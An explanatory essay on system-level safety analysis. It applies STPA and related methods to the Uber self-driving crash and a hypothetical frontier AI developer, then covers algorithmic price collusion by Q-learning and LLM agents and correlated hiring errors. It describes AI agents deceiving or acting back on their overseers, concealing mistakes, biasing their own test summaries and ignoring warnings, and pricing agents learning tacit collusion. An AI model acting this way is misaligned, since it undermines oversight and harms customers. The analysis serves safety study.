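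Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had more control than the operators in Elish's examples, because she had a clear view of the road and could have braked at any moment. Blaming her is therefore at least partly justified. But ATG had made her the main safeguard in an emergency, and had designed the system to pause for one second so that she could act, without alerting her when the pause began. It had also removed her colleague and seldom checked whether operators were paying attention. Her guilt doesn't rule out serious fault by ATG, and an account that covers only her phone use omits ATG's decisions.

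The changes ATG made after the crash are the best evidence that its earlier decisions mattered. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It ended action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and began keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In ATG's own simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. ATG removed much of the danger from its own cars even though Arizona had not changed its requirements by the time the NTSB reported. That makes ATG a better place to intervene than either Vasquez or the state, at least for ATG's cars. The state's rules matter more for other developers, which could still test in Arizona the way ATG had.

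Individuals can still be blamed in a system-level account, because most of the boxes in an AcciMap contain somebody's decision. An investigator can ask the usual actor-level questions about the decision to cut the crew to one. The phrase "inadequate safety culture" makes this harder because it describes a failing of the whole organisation without identifying anyone responsible. The NTSB counted 23 glances by Vasquez at her phone in the three minutes before the crash, but it did not report which managers approved the single-operator car or how many phone violations they knew about at the time.

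## A frontier AI developer analysed as a control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who constrains whom and what information comes back. Analysts start drawing it with management decisions, such as Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two. They can do this before any accident has happened. Some have begun to apply the approach to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models and use them on their own code and research.

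The theory behind it, which also underlies STAMP-CAST, comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers used to assume that accidents happen because a component fails, so more reliable components would prevent them. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this was true of fairly simple electromechanical machines but not of complex systems of people, organisations and software. Her central claim, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on the book, is that safety is emergent, "a system property, not a component property".

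NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably through an accident of this kind. According to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the standard handbook on Leveson's method with her, explains that the lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as touchdown, and the software turned off the engines, as it should have done on the ground. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, but the software had no instruction to ignore signals from unfolding legs. Testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the problem. An actor-level analyst could still ask which engineer knew about the vibration and should have told the programmers.

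Safety and reliability can also diverge in the other direction. A chatbot that crashes twice a day is unreliable but may never harm anyone.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or software, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and receives feedback about it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to change the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when that "process model" no longer matches the process, as on the lander.

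Dobbe applies this to a Dutch scandal in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that scored people's risk of committing it. In Dobbe's view, the authorities had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no safeguard against making one. With a more accurate algorithm, they would have accused fewer innocent families, but those families would still have needed a proper way to contest the decision.

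### A release decision made on late test results

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such problems in advance. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

Suppose a company has announced that it will release a new AI model on Monday. Its test team has finished most of its work, but a long test of how much the model helps people break into computer networks will run until Wednesday. A release committee can delay the release.

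A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as the theft of customers' money or data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the public can use a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities. The analyst draws the system's boundary around the company's own decisions because the company can control whether this hazard exists, but not whether criminals try to exploit the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a roofing firm that can fence the edges of the roof it is repairing, but not those of the house next door. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that nobody outside the company may use the model until its safeguards match its abilities.

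In the control structure, the board sets the committee's powers, the committee tells the product team to release or hold the model, and the product team controls customers' access. Test results and incident reports go up to the committee, which reports to the board. The diagram has levels, like an AcciMap, but its arrows show authority and information instead of causes.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the committee's power to hold the release.

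| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The committee lets the release go ahead on Monday, although a test is still running |
| The controller takes it, and this creates a hazard | The committee holds a release that would have fixed a dangerous flaw in the model already in use |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee orders a hold on Wednesday, after customers have built the model into their products |
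| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The committee lifts the hold when a partial result arrives, before the test has finished |

An analyst who did not go through the list might never consider that holding a release could be dangerous, because holding looks like the cautious choice.

The last step is to explain how the company could end up in the hazardous state. The committee's members may keep to the announced date even though they know a test is still running, because a delay would be costly and embarrassing. They may also be unaware of the test because the report they receive covers only the finished tests, all of which the model passed. The hazard can also arise when the committee decides correctly. It may order a hold, but a cloud company that resells the model may release it anyway because nobody told it about the hold. Or the product team may withdraw the model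 on Wednesday, after customers have already downloaded copies.

These scenarios call for different remedies. The company could refuse to announce a date until testing ends, require every report to list unfinished tests, include holds in its contracts with resellers, or keep the model on its own servers until all the results are in. Dismissing the committee's chair might help if the members knew about the unfinished test and a different chair would have insisted on waiting, but it would do little about a report that left the test out.

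### Perrow and the cost of extra checks

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which he developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, gives the company a reason to be wary of adding a second committee to check the first. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. Extra safety devices add complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a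 partial meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues accept the diagnosis but consider the conclusion too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy (adding backups). Engineers can also remove hazards or loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few customers first, so that a late result would affect fewer people. Adding a second committee as a backup might make matters worse if each committee assumed the other had read the full results.

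Dulac and colleagues acknowledge, however, that companies choose tightly coupled designs because they are often more efficient and can do more, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much efficiency and capability to give up for safety. Perrow's conclusion therefore still holds for any technology that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody is willing to simplify.

### One developer, reconstructed from public documents

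*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applied this kind of analysis to a frontier developer that uses an AI agent to write and run its own code. It defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. The paper left out Fault Tree Analysis and Bow-Tie, both of which Stanton and colleagues had scored for the Tempe crash, because these methods are designed to find failed parts and a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control might have neither.

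The developer in the analysis is hypothetical. Its description draws on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports and system cards (documents describing a model and its tests), research on controlling AI agents, and laws in force in California and the European Union. The developer is assumed to have substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what agents can access, and the analysis examines whether serious risks would remain.

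The first of their three methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for checking a system that exists only as a written plan. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the frameworks, reports and laws. Where these sources did not answer a governance question, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then used research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts to judge whether evidence supported each requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown.

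The first pass produced a control structure of 21 rows and about 50 points on which it was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents contain plenty of detail about day-to-day controls such as monitoring and code review, but much less about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries that California requires
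- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model in which the company has lost confidence
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which Californian law requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent.

There is a related gap in how the company enforces its rules. For example, the documents describe controls on access and commands but do not say who writes the policies these controls enforce. Human reviewers look at code changes one at a time, so nobody in the published structure is responsible for noticing that many small exceptions have added up to a much looser policy.

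Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with the authority to cut deployment back. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because their own table gives the same officer scaling decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, and their STPA model lets both the safety team and individual engineers stop a running agent. However, the documents do not name anyone who would pull back a model already in use across the company after confidence in it had fallen. This is a serious gap because early approval is only prudent if somebody can reverse it when the remaining audit results arrive.

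The second method was STPA. Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses and eight hazards and modelled three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the AI agent itself. One unsafe control action is that the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the decision needs slow approval or because the relevant alert is waiting in a queue. They used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, checked them, and used another instance of the model to group them into 35 general types. In one type, each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem. In another, a controller knows the safe action but would face adverse personal or organisational consequences for taking it.

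They used the third method, FRAM, to look for ways sound controls might weaken through ordinary use, and found four patterns. Staff may relax several controls over the same months, because all of them slow work down and none has caught anything lately. The company may upgrade to a more capable model while its monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. The agent's code may gradually fill the company's codebase, including the tests that reviewers use to judge the agent's later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation of a change may look to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. None of these patterns requires a malfunction or hostile intent. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

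### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company can assign a responsibility internally without announcing it. The missing executors are therefore a reason to ask a company who holds these powers, especially where the law already imposes a duty, but they are not evidence that nobody does. Relying on public documents limits FRAM the most, because its analysts are meant to observe how people actually work. The four patterns are plausible, but only a developer's own records could show, for example, whether reviewers are approving code more quickly each month.

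Other analysts could have reached different results from the same documents, because they would have to judge for themselves which losses matter, who counts as a controller and where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues set the boundary at the edge of the company, which keeps the analysis manageable but excludes rival developers. An analyst using that boundary can find that a release committee is under pressure to keep to its date, but has to treat the pressure as given. If the pressure comes from competition, including the rivals might lead to a different remedy, such as a rule that delays every company equally.

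Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because nobody outside the companies has the data to do so. This leaves a developer with dozens of problems and no indication of which to fix first. They leave the ranking to whoever applies the methods inside a particular company, with access to its incident histories and monitoring records. Under a separate proposal, developers would help outsiders check whether controls keep working over time by publishing aggregate figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention or the number of exceptions to access rules, and showing an auditor the full data in confidence. Audits of a developer's whole safety organisation are still uncommon.

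### Testing the model instead

Most of the safety evidence that frontier developers publish is about the model. Testers measure its capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, and its propensities, such as whether it hides a mistake when it has the chance. This is actor-level assurance, in which testers treat the model as something with abilities and tendencies of its own. The remedy for a bad result is to retrain the model, restrict it or not release it.

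Suppose two companies use the same model in the same way, but only one has given somebody the authority to withdraw it. The model's test results will be identical at both, but the company where nobody has that authority is much worse off if something goes wrong. Capability tests also cannot show whether a release committee will read the results before deciding.

A control structure has the opposite weakness. If a company replaces a harmless model with one that tends to conceal its mistakes, the diagram will look the same. Carlucci and colleagues list safeguards that do not match a model's capabilities as one of their eight hazards, but an analyst cannot tell whether a company has this problem without testing the model. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of assessment. For Monday's release, only the unfinished test can show how dangerous the model is, and the control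 structure determines whether anybody will act on the result.

### The charge that AI safety research overlooks organisations

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research badly neglects the organisational causes that recur in investigations of past disasters. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of model performance, and the title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry.) According to the paper, most of this research aims to improve components through better models, benchmarks and filters, or consists of audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce harm. The paper describes six "unlearned lessons" about poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, the suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the shifting of responsibility on to operators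 and users.

Their account of Silicon Valley Bank shows why better tests may not be enough. The bank's risk department ran an internal stress test, which correctly found that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A release committee that responded to an alarming result by raising the threshold for alarm would be making the same mistake, and a more accurate test would not prevent it.

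Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of quick organisational fixes. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic. They see more promise in site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and delay new features if a service exceeds it. They can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. An AI developer could similarly decide, before testing, which results would stop a release.

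The disasters are weaker evidence than they seem. Kroll and colleagues selected cases in which researchers had already identified organisational causes, and did not compare them with the many rushed, profit-driven organisations that had no disaster. The six lessons therefore identify conditions worth worrying about, but do not show how much each one raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also give a one-sided account of the Tempe crash. They attribute the operator's failure to complacency and describe her as a moral crumple zone, without mentioning that she was streaming a television show.

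Researchers who study model behaviour can accept that organisations matter and still defend their own work. Kroll and colleagues open with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The organisation failed because managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead with the launch despite engineers' warnings. But the engineers could give those warnings only because they knew how the rocket behaved in the cold. AI developers often lack equivalent knowledge of their models, so even a company that welcomed warnings might not receive any. In Dobbe's terms, research on model behaviour gives human controllers a model of the process they control.

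The organisational remedies may also transfer poorly. Kroll and colleagues draw several of these remedies from research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are said to have very few accidents despite dangerous work. Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations have nearly complete technical knowledge of what they do and face few conflicts between safety and other goals. Neither is true of a company developing a new AI model for sale.

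This does not refute the criticism, since Kroll and colleagues accept that technical work is necessary and argue only that it is not sufficient. The deeper disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially from hypothetical future systems, and argue that the danger comes from how components interact in real settings. Researchers who worry about loss of control see the model's own conduct as already part of those settings. Carlucci and colleagues cite a developer's published account of a model taking consequential actions despite specific warnings.

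### A controlled process that can act on its controllers

Ordinary machinery influences the people who supervise it only through what they observe of its operation, but an AI agent can influence them in many other ways. "Engineering a Safer World", an essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, applies her theory to AI and argues that a capable agent could "act back" on any level of the hierarchy above it, either because somebody directed it to or in pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend. Such an agent could mislead a user, sabotage research or help to lobby a government. The essay, whose author worked on loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore treats loss of control as a process in which damage at one level makes further damage easier.

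This creates difficulties for the methods. FRAM assumes that people and equipment are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent deliberately adapting its behaviour to defeat oversight would violate that assumption. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, but limits its own framework to a simple control system. It omits alignment, does not fully address systems with several agents or AI that modifies itself, and leaves open whether the framework could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general.

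Influence over the controllers can be unintentional. If the company in the release example uses its new model to write some of the tests and summarise the results for the committee, the committee's beliefs about the model will depend partly on the model's own work. Automating research can have a similar effect because, as the essay points out, a company with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers.

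STPA can still be useful here, because the analyst has to trace where each controller's information comes from. She can add an arrow from the model to the committee and propose that people who do not rely on the model check the results. But someone has to test the model to find out whether its summaries are accurate, and whether they become less accurate when the results put its release at risk, because the diagram does not show this.

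## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Carlucci and colleagues included only one company in their system and left out its rivals. An analyst of pricing software has to include the rivals, because customers can end up paying too much even when every seller's software does what its owner wanted. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing anyone who undercuts them. A cartel does this by agreement, while in tacit collusion the sellers never communicate and each responds only to the prices it observes.

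### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 per unit, and each shop can charge $1.50 or $1.90. The table gives their weekly profits in dollars, calculated with the demand formula from the experiments described below.

| | B charges $1.90 | B charges $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.90 | A 33.7, B 33.7 | A 13.6, B 37.4 |
| A charges $1.50 | A 37.4, B 13.6 | A 23.4, B 23.4 |

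If the shops compete for a single week, each earns more by charging $1.50, whatever the other charges. In equilibrium, both therefore charge $1.50, although each would earn more if both charged $1.90.

A price cut that raises a shop's profit for one week can lower its total profit when the shops compete repeatedly. Suppose each shop charges $1.90 if both charged the same price the week before, and $1.50 otherwise. If A cuts its price this week, it earns 37.4 instead of 33.7, a gain of 3.7. Because this week's prices differed, both shops charge $1.50 next week, and A earns 23.4, which is 10.3 less than without the cut. The week after, both return to $1.90. A has lost 6.6 overall, so if it expects this response, it has no reason to cut. B has no reason to skip the punishment either, since charging $1.90 while A charges $1.50 would earn it only 13.6 and lead to another week of punishment.

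A shop may value next week's profit less than this week's. If it values a dollar next week at δ dollars today, the price cut is unprofitable when 10.3δ is more than 3.7, or when δ is above about 0.36. A delay in B's response matters more than this discounting. If B checked A's prices only every four weeks, A could collect the extra 3.7 four times before a week of punishment cost it 10.3, and the cut would be profitable unless B punished for longer.

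Charging $1.50 every week is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium two independent learning programs will reach, so economists have run experiments.

### Programs that learned to retaliate

The best-known experiments are by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, an old and simple method in which a program learns by trial and error. Each of their programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, of which there were 225. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run value of each price after each pair. After every period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

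new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the last pair of prices, a is the price charged, π is the profit it earned, and the final term is the discounted value of the best price in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The program chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate.

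The programs had no instructions to collude, no information about demand, and no way to communicate except through prices. Across a wide range of settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, they ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist owning both firms would have made.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs that learn badly can also end up charging too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the first program's cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, or gave no weight to future profits, they priced close to the competitive level. These checks are the strongest evidence that the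 programs had learned something like the shops' rule above.

### Language models and three objections

The obvious objection was that the programs learned too slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or roughly eight years at five minutes a period. They began to raise prices well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent before recovering most of the way. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original learning time, but still thousands of periods.

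Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers a pricing agent built on GPT-4. In each period, the agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Both versions of the prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One repeated the importance of profit, while the other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods each time.

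Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The version that mentioned undercutting led to an average price of 1.69, and the other led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using only the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92, and the agents captured about 43 per cent of the available extra profit. Training time is therefore no longer a reason to think customers are protected from this kind of pricing.

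A second objection is that the result depends on the wording of the prompt. The evidence for this is mixed. In the pricing experiments, wording changed how far prices rose but never brought them down to the competitive level. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion in theory, made almost no difference. But in a set of auctions, one clause in the prompt determined whether the seller lost money. Agents bid almost the item's full value when reminded that higher bids win more often, but often bid well below it when reminded that lower bids mean higher profits.

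Whether retaliation keeps prices high is also less clear here than with Q-learning. When Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, those agents' prices were higher by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but the measured retaliation was weak. With the prompt that stressed profit, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in one period charged only about 1 cent less in the next, and with the other prompt about a fifth of a cent less. When agents with different prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. Fish and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but it leaves open the possibility that a seller could profit by switching to a more aggressive agent, in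 which case the high prices might not last.

The third objection, that the markets are too simple, is the hardest to answer. In the Q-learning experiments, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. When one firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent, and price cuts paid off in a sizeable share of cases. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that companies have used language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist, and that experiments with these models usually use identical or nearly identical agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) makes the same criticism of most research on pricing algorithms and adds that it rarely looks beyond two sellers. Fish and colleagues found high prices with unequal products and with different prompts, but both tests had only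 two sellers.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a newer study by Affonso that looks beyond competing sellers. The study found that a platform and the sellers on it can independently learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied this market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title.

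Stations do not announce buying such software, so the team looked for sudden changes, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

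Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and they were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase.

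This evidence largely answers the objection about simple markets, but it doesn't show what the software was doing. The team inferred which stations had adopted the software, did not know which product each station used, and reported no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software firm or petrol brand. A station that immediately matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival, but shoppers would expect a competitive station to do the same.

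### What each seller knew

At the actor level, each seller chose to hand its pricing to software, gave the software a goal and decided how closely to supervise it. Software companies claimed in promotional material cited by Clark and Ershov that most customers let the programs run without human intervention. Each seller also knew its own margins and could see its rivals' prices.

A company can do more to check and limit what its pricing algorithm does. It could run Calvano and colleagues' test in its own simulation, forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the other responds. If it uses a language model, it can read the notes the model writes when setting prices, and many commercial tools let the user set a maximum price. Asking the model is no use. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.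 They quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

A seller that ran these checks might find that its software kept prices high and not want to change it. In the German results, one station without the software was enough to prevent the increase in markets with two or three stations, so each owner was decisive by the test of changing one agent's conduct. But an owner whose competitors had all adopted the software would raise its margins by adopting it too, and any other owner in that position would have the same incentive. The actor-level account correctly identifies who could have prevented the higher prices, but explaining why no owner did so requires the system-level account.

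### Why there may be no agreement to find

Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices but not from charging high ones, so investigators look for messages, meetings and other signs of communication. Two pricing programs that learned separately leave no such signs, and Clark and Ershov conclude that a company adopting pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. In Fish and colleagues' example, customers pay more even though all the merchants act in good faith.

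The law has good reason to focus narrowly on agreements, because a high price may be due to costs or demand, and an investigator cannot inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. Software removes the second problem, because a court can order a company to hand over its program and test it in a simulated market. Some economists would therefore prohibit certain pricing rules instead of relying on evidence of communication, but it is hard to decide which ones. A ban on answering price cuts with price cuts would also prohibit ordinary competition, so a regulator would have to show that a rule made other sellers' cuts unprofitable and kept prices up over time.

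### The market around the sellers

Some markets make tacit collusion easier, whichever companies are in them. One condition is a small number of sellers, and in Germany six companies account for 84 per cent of fuel sales. Another is that sellers can respond quickly to each other's prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to a public database, so that drivers can compare them. The same data let a pricing program detect every competitor's price cut and respond before the cut has attracted many customers.

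Faster responses may raise prices even without learned punishments. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay model sellers whose software reacts automatically to slower competitors. A slow seller knows that the fast one will respond to any price cut, so it has less to gain by cutting, and both can end up charging more. In this model, prices can rise when only one seller has the better technology, while in the small German markets every station had to adopt pricing software before prices rose. Online shops and petrol stations may differ in this respect, or the German stations may have used a different kind of software.

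Shared software is another condition. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the product of a single company, a2i Systems. If competitors all buy from one supplier, it can coordinate their prices without any contact between them, which lawyers call "hub and spoke". Nobody outside the industry knows which competing stations shared a supplier, so Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software in use. The results would affect the remedy, because an authority could regulate one common supplier much more easily than many separate programs.

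### RealPage

The leading legal dispute about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to US landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and alleged that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. Prosecutors could therefore point to people exchanging information through an intermediary, which is absent from the experiments.

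In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. It imposed no financial penalty, according to *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (Real Estate News, 2025). RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic information to set rents, stop training its models on active leases, and stop modelling areas smaller than a state. According to the department's explanation of the judgment, RealPage also may not survey landlords for nonpublic information or arrange discussions of pricing strategy among them. A later Justice Department judgment against a property manager describes the RealPage judgment as entered, meaning it is in force.

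Renters brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, so the payments are not evidence of how much the software raised rents. State cases have continued separately, and nine states reached a settlement with the landlord LivCor in June 2026.

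The payments act on individual firms by making the conduct more expensive. The limits on data bind only one supplier, but they change the market in which its customers operate, because a landlord can no longer count on software informed by its competitors' confidential rents. These limits are a sensible remedy if the shared data caused the harm, but they would have had no effect in the experiments, where the programs used only their own results and public prices. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, made a similar objection to the settlement: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!"

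In Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*, RealPage's lawyer argues that using the confidential data lowered rents, because tenants typically paid less than the advertised rents. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument can be tested. If it is right, recommendations based only on advertised rents should now be higher.

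### Rules for every seller

A market-level remedy would apply to all sellers, whichever software they use. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested two measures that might be adopted if evidence of harm emerged: requiring companies accused of collusion to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and making software suppliers liable too. Testing would cover programs that never communicate, but the rematching experiment suggests that it could miss some collusion. A program's behaviour depends partly on its opponents, so one that competes in the laboratory may learn to collude in the market.

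Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Stations can still cut prices at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before and after the change at about 15,000 stations. The best time to buy became much easier to predict, but margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre.

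Jung and colleagues raise the possibility that predictable prices make tacit coordination easier. The two-shop game suggests how this could happen. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, while its competitors can match the cut at once, so experimenting with lower prices has become more costly.

The evidence for this is thin. The rule began everywhere on the same day, so there were no unaffected stations to compare against, and it came a month after the start of the Iran War had sharply raised fuel prices. The effect on petrol margins weakened over the two weeks, and diesel margins showed no clear change, although the same stations sell both fuels under the same rule. But prices had not fallen as hoped by September either, when the rule came before Germany's upper house, as ntv reported in *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?*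 (2026).

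## AI agents and shared models across many organisations

Pricing programs affect one another because each responds to the others' prices. Organisations that have no dealings with each other can still fail together if they rely on the same AI model. Suppose ten employers use software to screen job applicants, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it repeats its error whenever it sees the same applicant, the chance is one in five.

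In both cases, each employer's own audit shows that it wrongly rejected 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and the average qualified applicant gets two wrong rejections out of ten. But the rejections are distributed differently. If 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, they receive 20,000 wrong rejections in total. Independent errors spread these so widely that almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten employers, while a single shared model gives all 20,000 to the same 2,000 people.

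Even a little sharing greatly raises the chance that an applicant is rejected everywhere. If the ten decisions coincide for one applicant in ten and are independent for the rest, that chance is about 2 per cent, roughly 200,000 times what it would be if all the decisions were independent.

A single employer can also help qualified applicants by switching from the shared model to one with the same error rate but independent errors. The chance that every employer rejects a given qualified applicant then falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. The employer's own audit will show no improvement, since it still rejects a fifth of its qualified applicants, but it may gain by hiring good people whom the other employers reject.

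### Evidence from hiring

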